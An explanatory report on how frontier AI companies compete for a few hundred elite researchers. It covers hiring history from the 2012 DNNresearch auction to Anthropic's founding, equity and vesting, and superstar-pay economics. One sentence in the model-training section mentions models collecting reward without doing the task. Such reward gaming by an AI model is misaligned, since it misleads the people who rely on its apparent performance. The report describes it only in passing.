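# The competition for elite researchers between frontier AI companies

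## What are AI companies competing for when they hire elite researchers?

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems compete for customers, investment, computer chips and electricity. They also compete for a small group of researchers and engineers whose decisions noticeably change how good a new model is or how soon it arrives. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the companies have recruited these people much as sports clubs recruit star players, and for comparable pay.

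Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. At the end of 2026, the American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google's DeepMind division makes Gemini. Elon Musk founded xAI, which now belongs to his company SpaceX. In China, the technology groups ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent train large models, as do the younger companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax. American developers still lead. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), one of them releases a leading model every few months, and a Chinese model that anyone can download follows close behind. Start-ups founded by famous researchers, such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, hire from the same talent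 pool.

### How a model is made

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers in two main stages. In pre-training, the program predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text and code, and after every attempt an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. This takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it on examples of good answers, then giving it tasks in areas such as mathematics or programming and reinforcing whatever behaviour led to success.

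Alongside both stages, researchers run experiments, mostly on smaller models, to find out which changes to include in the next big training run. Engineers also build the systems that split one calculation across thousands of chips and recover when some chips fail.

Most of model training runs by itself once it starts, but people have to make some choices before anyone knows how they will turn out. Chinese researchers call these choices collectively the "recipe", according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 report by the technology outlet 36Kr on hiring at Chinese AI companies. The recipe covers the size of the model, the proportions of the data mix, the training route and various small tricks. These choices constrain one another. On a fixed computing budget, a model twice the size can train on only about half as much data. Small experiments help, but an improvement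 in a small model sometimes vanishes in a large one, so somebody has to decide which results to trust. The ability to choose experiments worth running and read their results correctly is usually called research taste.

Researchers also need judgment during the training run. If errors suddenly rise, the team must decide whether to wait for them to fall or go back to an earlier saved version and lose days of work. In post-training, researchers choose which tasks to reward and have to notice when a model is collecting the reward without doing the task.

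A mistaken research direction can cost a company far more than several researchers earn in a year. Wallstreetcn reports that one complete experiment on a large model can use computing worth tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes more than 100 million (roughly $14 million). Even very intelligent researchers rarely get the experience that helps people avoid such mistakes, because only a few companies own enough chips to train at the largest scale, and each lets only a few people direct a run. Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, had run more than 4,000 chips on a single effort in 2024, when even experience with 1,000 was rare. When Liu left to start a company, so many investors came that Liu turned most of them away.

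### Three groups that share one name

Press coverage uses "AI talent" for groups of very different sizes. In April 2025 Zeki Data (2025), a British firm that tracks technical staff, published a report on the "top 800,000" people in AI. It also listed 2,000 leading researchers and engineers for frontier models, according to The Mainstream's *Frontier AI Moneyball reveals a new generation of talent*. Neither group is the one that chief executives compete to hire.

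The broadest relevant group is the research and advanced-engineering staff of the large developers, which numbers in the tens of thousands. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports Zeki's count of 20,900 people at ten companies. The count is based on public information and is probably too low. It also excludes managers and executives, including some of the most sought-after people.

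Elite researchers are a much smaller group within or just above that staff. They are the core contributors to a leading model, whose decisions visibly affect the result. The best-known estimate comes from eight sources in Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions* (May 2025), who put the number between a few dozen and around a thousand. A year later, Mealha wrote in Euronews' *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* that perhaps a few hundred people could build frontier systems at scale, but did not explain the figure. For China alone, a headhunter told 36Kr that about 200 people could lead a large pre-training effort, and a ByteDance recruiter recalled a 2024 target list of a few hundred names.

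These estimates are the impressions of people who hire, and headhunters have an interest in making candidates seem scarce. Team sizes provide a rough check. In June 2025 Meta wanted about 50 top researchers for a new group, a source told Axios (*Mark Zuckerberg's supersized AI ambitions*, 2025). By September the core of that group, TBD Lab, reportedly had about 50 members (Fortune, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared it to a boat in which everyone has to contribute, and said that one person who does not pull their weight does far more harm there than elsewhere in the company. If ten developers each had a core team of that size, they would employ about 500 elite researchers in total. "Several hundred" is therefore a fair reading of the evidence, with a thousand as a plausible upper end.

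Technical leaders are the few elite researchers who also set a developer's research direction and draw other researchers to it. Wallstreetcn reports that only a handful of people at the top of each Chinese model team receive the highest pay. At each large company, a headhunter counted another 10 to 20 people whose moves the whole industry notices. Some of Reuters' sources may well have meant only such leaders when they said "a few dozen", which would partly explain why that range is so wide.

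A technical leader who moves can bring along other researchers or supply experience that the new company lacks. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recruited 20 OpenAI employees before she announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. By May the team had grown to about 60, though it still had no product on the market. Mealha attributes Murati's value to this ability to attract other researchers. ByteDance needed experience with large models. The head of its model division, Seed, was an experienced engineer who had worked mostly on search, advertising and recommendation and had never trained a large model. In 2025 the company hired Wu Yonghui, a former research vice-president at Google DeepMind who had worked closely on Gemini.

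### Talent as infrastructure

Most companies treat recruitment as a support function. They wait for a vacancy, then fill it as quickly and cheaply as they can. But they plan and pay for infrastructure, such as a power supply or a data centre, before they need it. Their other assets lose value without it, and work stops when it fails. If elite researchers are infrastructure in this sense, the same should be true of them.

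There is good evidence that some developers plan their hiring ahead. Meta decided that it wanted about 50 people and then went looking for them, rather than filling existing vacancies. A headhunter who works for several Chinese companies said that ByteDance recruits at a steady pace whether or not it is short of staff. The headhunter said that Tencent hires in bursts while it is putting a team together, which is closer to the usual pattern.

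The claim that other assets lose value without the right people has the clearest support, because the companies hiring researchers explain their spending this way. In a July 2025 interview with The Information, quoted by Siegler, Zuckerberg said that a company about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should "do whatever it takes" to get the 50 or 70 best researchers. A Chinese headhunter told 36Kr that a company with the right people does not waste its chips and data. Zuckerberg also said that having the most computing power per researcher in turn attracts researchers, as TechRepublic's *Meta's Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'* reports.

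Losing such people may disrupt work without halting it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay. Some competitors evidently expect more damage. An employee of one large Chinese company told 36Kr that it had identified the ten most important people at Seed and set about approaching all of them. The company planned to encourage those who would not switch to leave and start their own companies, and to help them with funding. Yet Seed lost nearly 70 senior technical staff in 2025 and carried on. A ByteDance employee explained that the company deliberately keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that if a rival takes one whole team, the other can fill the gap. A rich developer can pay for a spare team, but a start-up with 60 people cannot, so losing one person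 is a much greater threat to the start-up.

Founders and chief executives recruit elite researchers personally, which is the clearest difference from ordinary hiring. When Noam Brown, a researcher known for work on AI reasoning, looked for a job in 2023, he had lunch with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, played poker at the home of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and was visited by an investor who came by private jet. Musk phones candidates for xAI, two people told Reuters. Zuckerberg spent the summer of 2025 phoning researchers and, according to 36Kr, brought homemade soup to some of those Meta wanted from OpenAI. He also reportedly had desks at headquarters moved so that the new team would sit near him, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers*. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, took eight months to recruit Wu Yonghui. Few chief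 executives would spend their scarce time filling an ordinary vacancy. Their attention does not always decide the outcome, however. Brown turned down at least one better-paid offer and chose OpenAI because it would put people and computing power behind the research he wanted to do.

### Shares, vesting and pre-IPO equity

AI companies try to keep elite researchers from resigning mainly by giving them much of their pay in shares, which are small pieces of ownership that become worth more as the company's value rises. The shares vest, meaning they become the researcher's own gradually, on a schedule. For example, a researcher might join with a promise of 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after two years, she owns 2,000 shares and gives up the other 2,000. A rival that wants to hire her will probably have to make up that loss as well as offer a better salary.

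A shorter vesting schedule makes an offer more attractive, but its incentive to stay ends sooner. Reuters reported that Google DeepMind cut vesting on some packages from four years to three. An investor told 36Kr that stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can retain people whom a competitor might poach but not those who truly want to found a company.

Pre-IPO equity means shares in a company that has not yet held an initial public offering, the sale that lists it on a stock exchange. Such shares are hard to sell. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), no public market existed for its main class of shares before its offering. Pre-IPO shares can also become worthless if the company fails. They appeal to employees because they are granted at the private valuation at the time, and the employee keeps any later gain.

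Anthropic shows how large that gain can be. Its last private funding round before the listing gave it an expected valuation of $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In November 2026 it went public at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, as AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports. Shares worth $10 million at the private valuation would have been worth around $15 million at the offering price, allowing for the new shares issued in the listing. Someone who joined years earlier, at a far lower valuation, would have gained many times more.

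This is why the date of joining matters. Palazzolo described an earlier case in which OpenAI's recruits had to arrive before a share sale closed, because the company would price later grants at a higher valuation, with less room to rise. Several current and former Google DeepMind employees told Nolan in 2026 that pre-IPO stock at OpenAI and Anthropic was helping to draw colleagues away. Google could not match that stock because its parent company's shares have traded publicly for two decades. Its employees can sell their shares easily but cannot hope for the jump in value that a listing may bring.

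Anthropic has now given up the same advantage with new recruits, but its existing staff can turn shares into cash. They could sell 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). ByteDance, which remains private, has a partial substitute for public trading. It grants employees in its AI business separate "Doubao shares", named after its chatbot, at a stated price. Employees get opportunities to sell these shares back to the company, and they can take more of their cash pay as Doubao shares.

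## How did hiring a few researchers become a strategic decision?

Between 2012 and 2021, four events convinced technology companies that a few researchers were worth competing for, and each event helped cause the next. Google bought a three-person company, then a laboratory of several dozen people. Investors who feared Google's lead founded OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic.

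### An auction for three people

In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, who taught computer science in Toronto, and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, published a paper on AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs. AlexNet was a neural network, made up of many simple calculating units, and training adjusted the strength of the connections between them. Language models work on the same principle. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up.

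Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered the three $12 million to work in Beijing, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history based on more than 80 interviews. Hinton declined. "We did not know how much we were worth," he said later. The three set up a company, DNNresearch, and invited bids for it.

Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a small London start-up, bid in the auction for Hinton and his two students. DeepMind soon dropped out. The others pushed the price to $20 million and then $25 million. Microsoft quit above $30 million, came back at $37 million and quit again. Google and Baidu kept bidding up to $44 million. The bids were still rising, but Hinton and the students stopped the auction there because they wanted to work for Google. Fortune (2024) also gives $44 million as the final price, which is nearly $15 million a person.

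DNNresearch had no product, and its best-known method was already public. Competitors did not need rare equipment to repeat the work, since AlexNet had been trained on two gaming graphics cards, but they lacked people who knew how to make such networks learn. Most of the field had long regarded neural networks as a dead end, and few good universities had a group working on them. The students who believed in them therefore came to Hinton, as he described in a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025).

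The bidders also had some evidence that neural networks would be profitable. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton recalled that two of his other students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, had shown in 2009 that neural networks could beat existing technology at one part of speech recognition. The improvement was small, but by 2012 Google had built the technology into its Android phones, which caught up with Apple's Siri. That success gave companies a reason to pay for another group of Hinton's students.

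Hinton wanted several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties and could not earn that as an academic. Google had recently given his research group $600,000, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). It now paid more than 70 times as much to employ three of the group's members, one of them part-time.

Google got a lot of research for its money. Hinton stayed for ten years and worked on distillation, a widely used way of transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Sutskever helped invent sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one string of words into another and became important for machine translation. But he left after less than three years, which showed that acquiring a company did not guarantee that its researchers would stay.

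### Google buys DeepMind

After the auction, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, decided that his company had to sell because the tech giants were paying so much for researchers, according to Metz and colleagues. He had started DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything a human brain can. He had always told employees that the company would stay independent, which he believed was the best protection against dangerous uses of its technology.

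Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind, which had built a program that learned to play old Atari video games. A demonstration had impressed Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Google's purchase of the company became public in January 2014.

Reports of what Google paid for DeepMind differ widely. *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (Oreskovic and Roumeliotis, 2014) relayed a figure of $400 million from the technology site Re/code, which gave no source, and Google declined to comment. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) put the price above $500 million, and Metz and colleagues later gave $650 million. The last figure is the most credible because it agrees with the £400 million, then worth about $660 million, reported in City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. The $400 million figure may have come from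 someone confusing pounds with dollars.

DeepMind had no revenue, so the price must again have reflected its staff and what they might build. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in the field, told MIT Technology Review that DeepMind employed about a dozen experts in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, on a staff of about 50. Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind* relays a higher staff count of about 75. Bengio thought this concentration of experts was the main reason for the purchase. By his count, Google paid more than $50 million for each expert. Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014) quotes a Re/code passage in which sources also called the deal largely a talent acquisition and said that Page had led it personally.

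DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, although Facebook offered them more money. They insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any artificial general intelligence it produced. Google accepted these conditions, but Mark Zuckerberg refused. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, co-founder Demis Hassabis also preferred Google because he had concluded from talking to Zuckerberg that Facebook's founder did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. So by 2014 a few researchers could already demand a say in how their employer would use their work, and could turn down the highest bidder to get it.

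DeepMind stayed in London, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, which most researchers had expected to take another ten years. Competitors had started building their own research groups. Facebook had set one up in September 2013 and recruited Yann LeCun of New York University to run it. In 2015 Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and other technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals, four times as much as in 2010, according to figures from the data firm Quid cited in The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016). That total covers all kinds of AI deals, so it is a better measure of the general rush into AI than of the price of researchers.

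### OpenAI recruits from Google and Facebook

Google's purchase of DeepMind also made an enemy of Elon Musk, who had invested in the company to stay close to a technology he thought might destroy humanity, and had tried to buy it himself. He made a profit on the sale but lost his influence over DeepMind. In the summer of 2015 Musk and Page argued about the danger of AI at Musk's birthday party, where Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital minds. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator. By the end of the year they had founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, which Toronto Life describes as Musk's "$1-billion" project.

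OpenAI had no technology to start from, so its first task was to recruit researchers. Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, asked Bengio who the best young researchers were and approached them one by one. The most important was Sutskever, who had joined Google when it bought DNNresearch.

The established laboratories tried to outbid OpenAI. In December 2015, shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the new team "massive counteroffers". He proposed raising all their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Musk offered to phone anyone who was wavering. Their emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, who had spent time at both Google and Facebook, told Wired in 2016 that rival offers had reached two or three times his market value, and that their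 extravagance had put him off.

OpenAI could not offer shares, but it attracted researchers with high salaries as well as its mission. Non-profits in the United States have to disclose what they pay their best-paid staff, and OpenAI's tax filing for 2016, which the New York Times reported on in 2018, showed more than $1.9 million for Sutskever. Ian Goodfellow, another researcher from Google, received more than $800,000 despite joining only in March, and was back at Google about a year later. Sutskever said he had turned down offers of several times what OpenAI paid him. The mission evidently let OpenAI hire researchers for less, though it still paid them far more than non-profits usually pay.

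OpenAI had hired the right people but was still not self-sufficient. In late 2017 Musk tried to take control of OpenAI and merge its work with that of his car company Tesla, which was developing supercomputers. When the other founders resisted, Musk left, and OpenAI suddenly needed money. Altman created a for-profit company under the non-profit, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI's researchers could now train much larger models, though some of them disliked the terms of the investment.

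### The transformer authors leave Google

OpenAI's later models depended on an idea from Google. In 2017 eight people there published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. This type of neural network represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly compares those lists to work out which words in a passage are relevant to one another. The transformer is the "T" in GPT, OpenAI's series of language models.

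"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by 2023. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Most of the others founded companies, including Aidan Gomez, who co-founded Cohere, and Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI. Shazeer returned to Google in 2024 and left again in 2026.

Google could still use the idea after they left, as could anyone else from the day the paper appeared, though their departure is often told as the story of how Google lost its lead. At a conference in 2025, Hinton asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whether the company regretted publishing the paper, and Dean said no (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*). Dean could hardly have said otherwise in public, though Google had also gained a great deal from research that other laboratories published.

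Google also had the ability to build a chatbot. Hinton, who was still there, said that it had systems very similar to ChatGPT a year before OpenAI released it. He thought Google may have held them back to protect its reputation, whereas OpenAI had no reputation to lose. That caution hurt Google's share price, which had fallen 11 per cent three months after ChatGPT appeared. It had also led Shazeer to leave in 2021, after the company declined to release a chatbot he had helped to build. When the eight authors left, Google lost whatever they would have done next, including the companies they might have built inside it, and nobody can put a reliable figure on that loss.

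### A group leaves OpenAI and founds Anthropic

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on large language models, including GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and other former colleagues founded Anthropic. Metz and colleagues count about 15 engineers and scientists in the group that started the company, which itself names seven founders.

Several of them had done the work that later set the direction of the industry. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the 2020 study *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with Amodei as its senior author. They trained many models of different sizes and found that the error in predicting the next piece of text fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. If data and computing power were not the limit, the error was proportional to N<sup>−0.076</sup>, where N is the number of parameters,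 so each doubling of the model cut the error by about 5 per cent. This held over a very wide range of sizes, so a laboratory could estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it. People who trusted the curve therefore had a reason for spending that others still thought reckless.

Accounts differ on why the group left. In an interview with Fortune, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said that its members held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues: that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that scale alone would not give a model good values, so safety needed separate work. He said they also trusted one another and wanted to work together. Metz and colleagues describe a harsher break, citing five people familiar with the matter. In their account, Amodei thought the Microsoft deal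 was making OpenAI too commercial, and he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left when that failed.

The two accounts are compatible. Amodei was speaking as the head of a company trying to win customers, and he had little reason to discuss a failed attempt to oust a competitor's chief executive. Pay plays no part in either account, and in both, people who had worked together left together. A rival would have found it much harder to hire them one at a time.

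Five years later Anthropic was one of the leading American developers, and AP reported that its stock-market listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion.

The founding of Anthropic in 2021 is the best example of a small group changing the relative positions of the frontier developers. Its founders had little except their experience and reputation, and they could not have competed on those alone. In 2023 Amazon invested $4 billion in the company and Google $2 billion, together about nine times what Google had paid for DeepMind. Both run large cloud-computing businesses that rent out the kind of chips Anthropic needed.

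The team existed before investors chose to fund it, which suggests that not every competent team would have succeeded with the same money. Google's investment is especially strong evidence, because Google already had DeepMind, its own chips and thousands of researchers, and still bought a stake in a competitor. Its motives were mixed, since a fast-growing AI company is also a valuable cloud customer. But it could have looked for such a customer in many places, and very few teams had already trained a model like GPT-3.

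OpenAI's record after the split fits less well with the idea that a few people decide everything. The company lost the head of its language-model work and some of the main contributors to its most important papers, and it gained a formidable competitor, but it did not visibly slow down. By August 2022 it could show Bill Gates an early GPT-4 that correctly answered 59 of 60 questions on an advanced biology test. That November it released ChatGPT, well before Anthropic had a public product. Enough people who knew how to train large models had stayed, and OpenAI still had Microsoft's money and computers.

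Anthropic's history proves that about 15 people with the right experience could start a leading developer if others supplied billions of dollars. But Anthropic is famous because it succeeded, so its history can't be used to estimate how often such companies succeed. Other respected researchers left large laboratories in the same years and raised a great deal of money, and most of their companies never reached the frontier.

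## Why can one researcher matter when computing costs billions?

Research compute is the computing power that a company uses for experiments and training, as opposed to serving customers. If a company spends $10 billion a year on it, a researcher whose decisions make it 1 per cent more productive is worth $100 million a year. The same researcher doing the same work would be worth $10 million a year at a company that spends $1 billion.

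This calculation values the improvement at what the company would have paid for 1 per cent more computing. The real value could be higher if a better model comes out sooner, or lower if the company had no good use for the extra capacity. Nobody has measured the 1 per cent, so the calculation shows why a very high price might be reasonable, but not whether any particular researcher is worth it. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that $100 million could be reasonable for an AI star at a company like Meta. That is about 0.16 per cent of the $62.4 billion profit Meta reported for 2024.

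### Small differences in ability, large differences in pay

In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how people who are only slightly better than their competitors can earn many times as much. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gives the two conditions for this: one person's work must reach a large market, and a larger amount of worse work must be a poor substitute for better work. A popular singer meets both conditions, because a single recording can serve every listener and two dull songs do not make up for a good one. A plumber fails the first, because he can fix only one sink at a time. In American wage data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

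One researcher can matter because a developer serves all its users with a handful of models, so a single improvement reaches everyone. The developer can also run only a limited number of large experiments, and two fairly good researchers may not replace one who knows which experiments to run.

Rosen's result means that a small gap in ability can produce a large gap in pay, but it does not show that the gap in ability is small. Perri (2012) points out in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* that stars also earn outsized sums in markets that don't meet Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality do not always lead to large differences in earnings. Pay is therefore a poor guide to how much better a star is, and there is no good direct measure. Epoch AI notes that existing tests of research skill use small, isolated tasks, whereas frontier work involves millions of lines of code,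 vague goals and extensive coordination.

Rosen's theory does not explain which company gets the star. In 2008, Gabaix and Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* explained this for chief executives with an assignment model, which matches people of different ability to companies of different size. Suppose researcher A would make research compute 1 per cent more productive and researcher B 0.9 per cent. The difference is worth $10 million a year to a company with a $10 billion budget and $1 million to one with a $1 billion budget, so the larger company outbids the smaller one for A. It has to pay A at least $1 million more than B earns. If a third company with a $9 billion budget joins the bidding, the pay gap rises to at least $9 million, even though A's ability has not changed.

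Gabaix and Landier assume a competitive market in which every company hires one chief executive, companies agree on who is better, and a given amount of talent raises the value of any company by the same percentage. With the values they consider realistic, their result is:

pay = D × (size of a reference company)<sup>2/3</sup> × (size of the executive's own company)<sup>1/3</sup>

In the model, the largest company in the country is about 250 times the size of the 250th largest, which is the reference company. Chief executives' pay rises with the cube root of company size. The cube root of 250 is 6.3, so the largest company's chief executive earns over 500 per cent more than the reference company's. Yet if the reference company could replace its chief executive with the best one, its value would rise by only 0.016 per cent.

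The formula also predicts that if one company becomes eight times larger while the others stay the same, its chief executive's pay doubles, but if all companies become eight times larger, pay rises eightfold everywhere. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American companies rose sixfold, and so did their chief executives' pay. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later tested the theory in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, using years that the original study had not covered. Average company value fell 17 per cent in 2007–2009, and pay fell 28 per cent. Over the next two years, value rose 19 per cent and pay rose 22 per cent. Pay moved in the predicted direction both times, though it fell by more than the theory predicts.

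If the same forces apply to researchers, their pay should rise with the computing budgets of all frontier developers, even if nobody becomes more skilled. Gabaix and Landier also found that when a few companies overpay, pay can rise substantially throughout the market, so one aggressive bidder could make researchers more expensive for everyone. The comparison with chief executives is imperfect, because a company needs only one chief executive but can hire dozens of elite researchers. Still, the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago found that superstar pay in AI occurs mainly at large organisations with a lot of computing power, as an assignment model would predict.

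Pay is an unreliable measure of strategic importance, as the 0.016 per cent figure shows. A company may sensibly pay a fortune for someone slightly better than the next candidate, yet lose that person with little effect on its position. A researcher can change the balance between companies only by being much better than the alternatives or by supplying something the company cannot get from anyone else.

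### Why extra staff cannot always replace good judgment

A company that loses a star could try to make up for it by hiring more people. Economists often study such choices with a production function, a formula that relates the inputs of work to its output. One common type has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (aK<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)L<sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>

Here Y is research output, K is research compute and L is research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). When this elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

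If a = 0.5 and r = −1, the elasticity is 0.5, and output is 1 when K = L = 1. If the company then doubles its staff, L<sup>−1</sup> falls to one half and output rises by a third, to 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33. With an unlimited number of people, the labour term shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2, so hiring without more computing cannot more than double output.

Research taste is different because it changes how much the company learns from each unit of computing. It acts as a multiplier on K. Someone who chose experiments so well that each taught twice as much would in effect turn K = 1 into K = 2. That is an extreme improvement, but it makes the comparison easy to see:

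| Situation | Effective computing (K) | Staff (L) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Twice the staff | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Experiments teach twice as much | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| A company with plenty of staff | 1 | 10 | 1.82 |
| The same company with twice the staff | 1 | 20 | 1.90 |
| The same company, experiments teach twice as much | 2 | 10 | 3.33 |

At the starting point, better taste and extra staff are equally valuable, but taste matters more once many people at a company are competing for the same chips. Doubling the staff from 10 to 20 then adds about 5 per cent to output, while doubling what researchers learn from each experiment adds 83 per cent and raises the ceiling on output from 2 to 4. A researcher who makes computing 1 per cent more productive at this company adds about as much as a 10 per cent increase in staff, or 100 average hires if the company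 employs 1,000 researchers.

Epoch AI describes a hypothetical developer that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher would gain useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers helps little if they all arrive at the same two insights.

One researcher might not matter much, because other people have different ideas and can divide up the work. But when searchers do not coordinate, each extra one adds less, as Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Each searcher can reach only the lower part of a tree, and finds apples at a rate proportional to how many are left there. Suppose the reachable part holds 60 per cent of the apples and each searcher picks half of what remains. One searcher picks 30 per cent of all the apples, two pick 45 per cent and three pick 52.5 per cent. Adding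 more searchers never brings the total above 60 per cent, but one person with a longer reach can. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at the AI evaluator METR, devised the model to compare AI agents with people, and Epoch AI applies it to researchers of equal quality. The model also implies that stars lose value as they become more common, since the fifth star on a team may mostly find what the first four would have found anyway.

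Research taste is distinct from programming skill. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development, represents the two separately and treats faster programming as a way to set up experiments sooner. As programming gets faster, the supply of computing for experiments increasingly limits progress, and taste determines how much progress a given amount of computing produces.

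Taste can help only if past experiments help predict the results of future ones. In the draft *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) compares the search for ideas to exploring hidden terrain. Someone who understands the terrain's pattern can skip most of the tests, but if every point's height is random, the only way to find a peak is to test as many points as possible. Cunningham is writing about the value of AI to innovation, but the argument applies equally to human judgment. Language models have some pattern of this kind, since their errors fall smoothly as they grow, though researchers can misread it.

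For example, the scaling laws of 2020, which several of Anthropic's founders helped to discover, led developers to spend extra computing mainly on larger models and less on additional text. In 2022 a team led by Jordan Hoffmann at DeepMind found that the model and its training data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the earlier mistake to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates that a developer at 2023 computing levels could get the same performance with 3.7 times less computing by following the newer advice. That estimate assumes that developers had been following the old advice, which is uncertain for many models.

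A 3.7-fold saving is far larger than the 1 per cent in the earlier calculation, so good judgment about a few experiments can be worth billions. But the people who misread the curve were among the best in the field, so it is hard to tell in advance whose judgment will be reliable. And once DeepMind published the correction, its competitors could use it for free.

### Can labour replace computing?

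The ceiling in the worked example exists only if computing and labour are complements. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* presented people in the field with a hypothetical scenario of faster AI research, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. Their answers are informed opinion, whereas Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from companies' actual behaviour.

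They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. If companies readily use more computing per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing, the two inputs are probably substitutes. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and companies used far more of it per person. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above 1. If that figure is right, scarce computing puts no ceiling on what a company can achieve by adding researchers, and more people can largely make up for the shortage.

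Whitfill and Wu then accounted for experiments becoming more expensive as the best models grow, since small tests can mislead. They measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Each of these had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra people achieve nothing without extra experiments.

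The choice between these estimates depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the available data don't show whether they can. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Their staff numbers include people who do no research. When they calculated computing prices another way, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to make labour and computing complements. The most important limitation here is that they treated all labour as equally skilled, so their study is evidence about whether headcount can replace computing, but not direct evidence about the value of an exceptional researcher.

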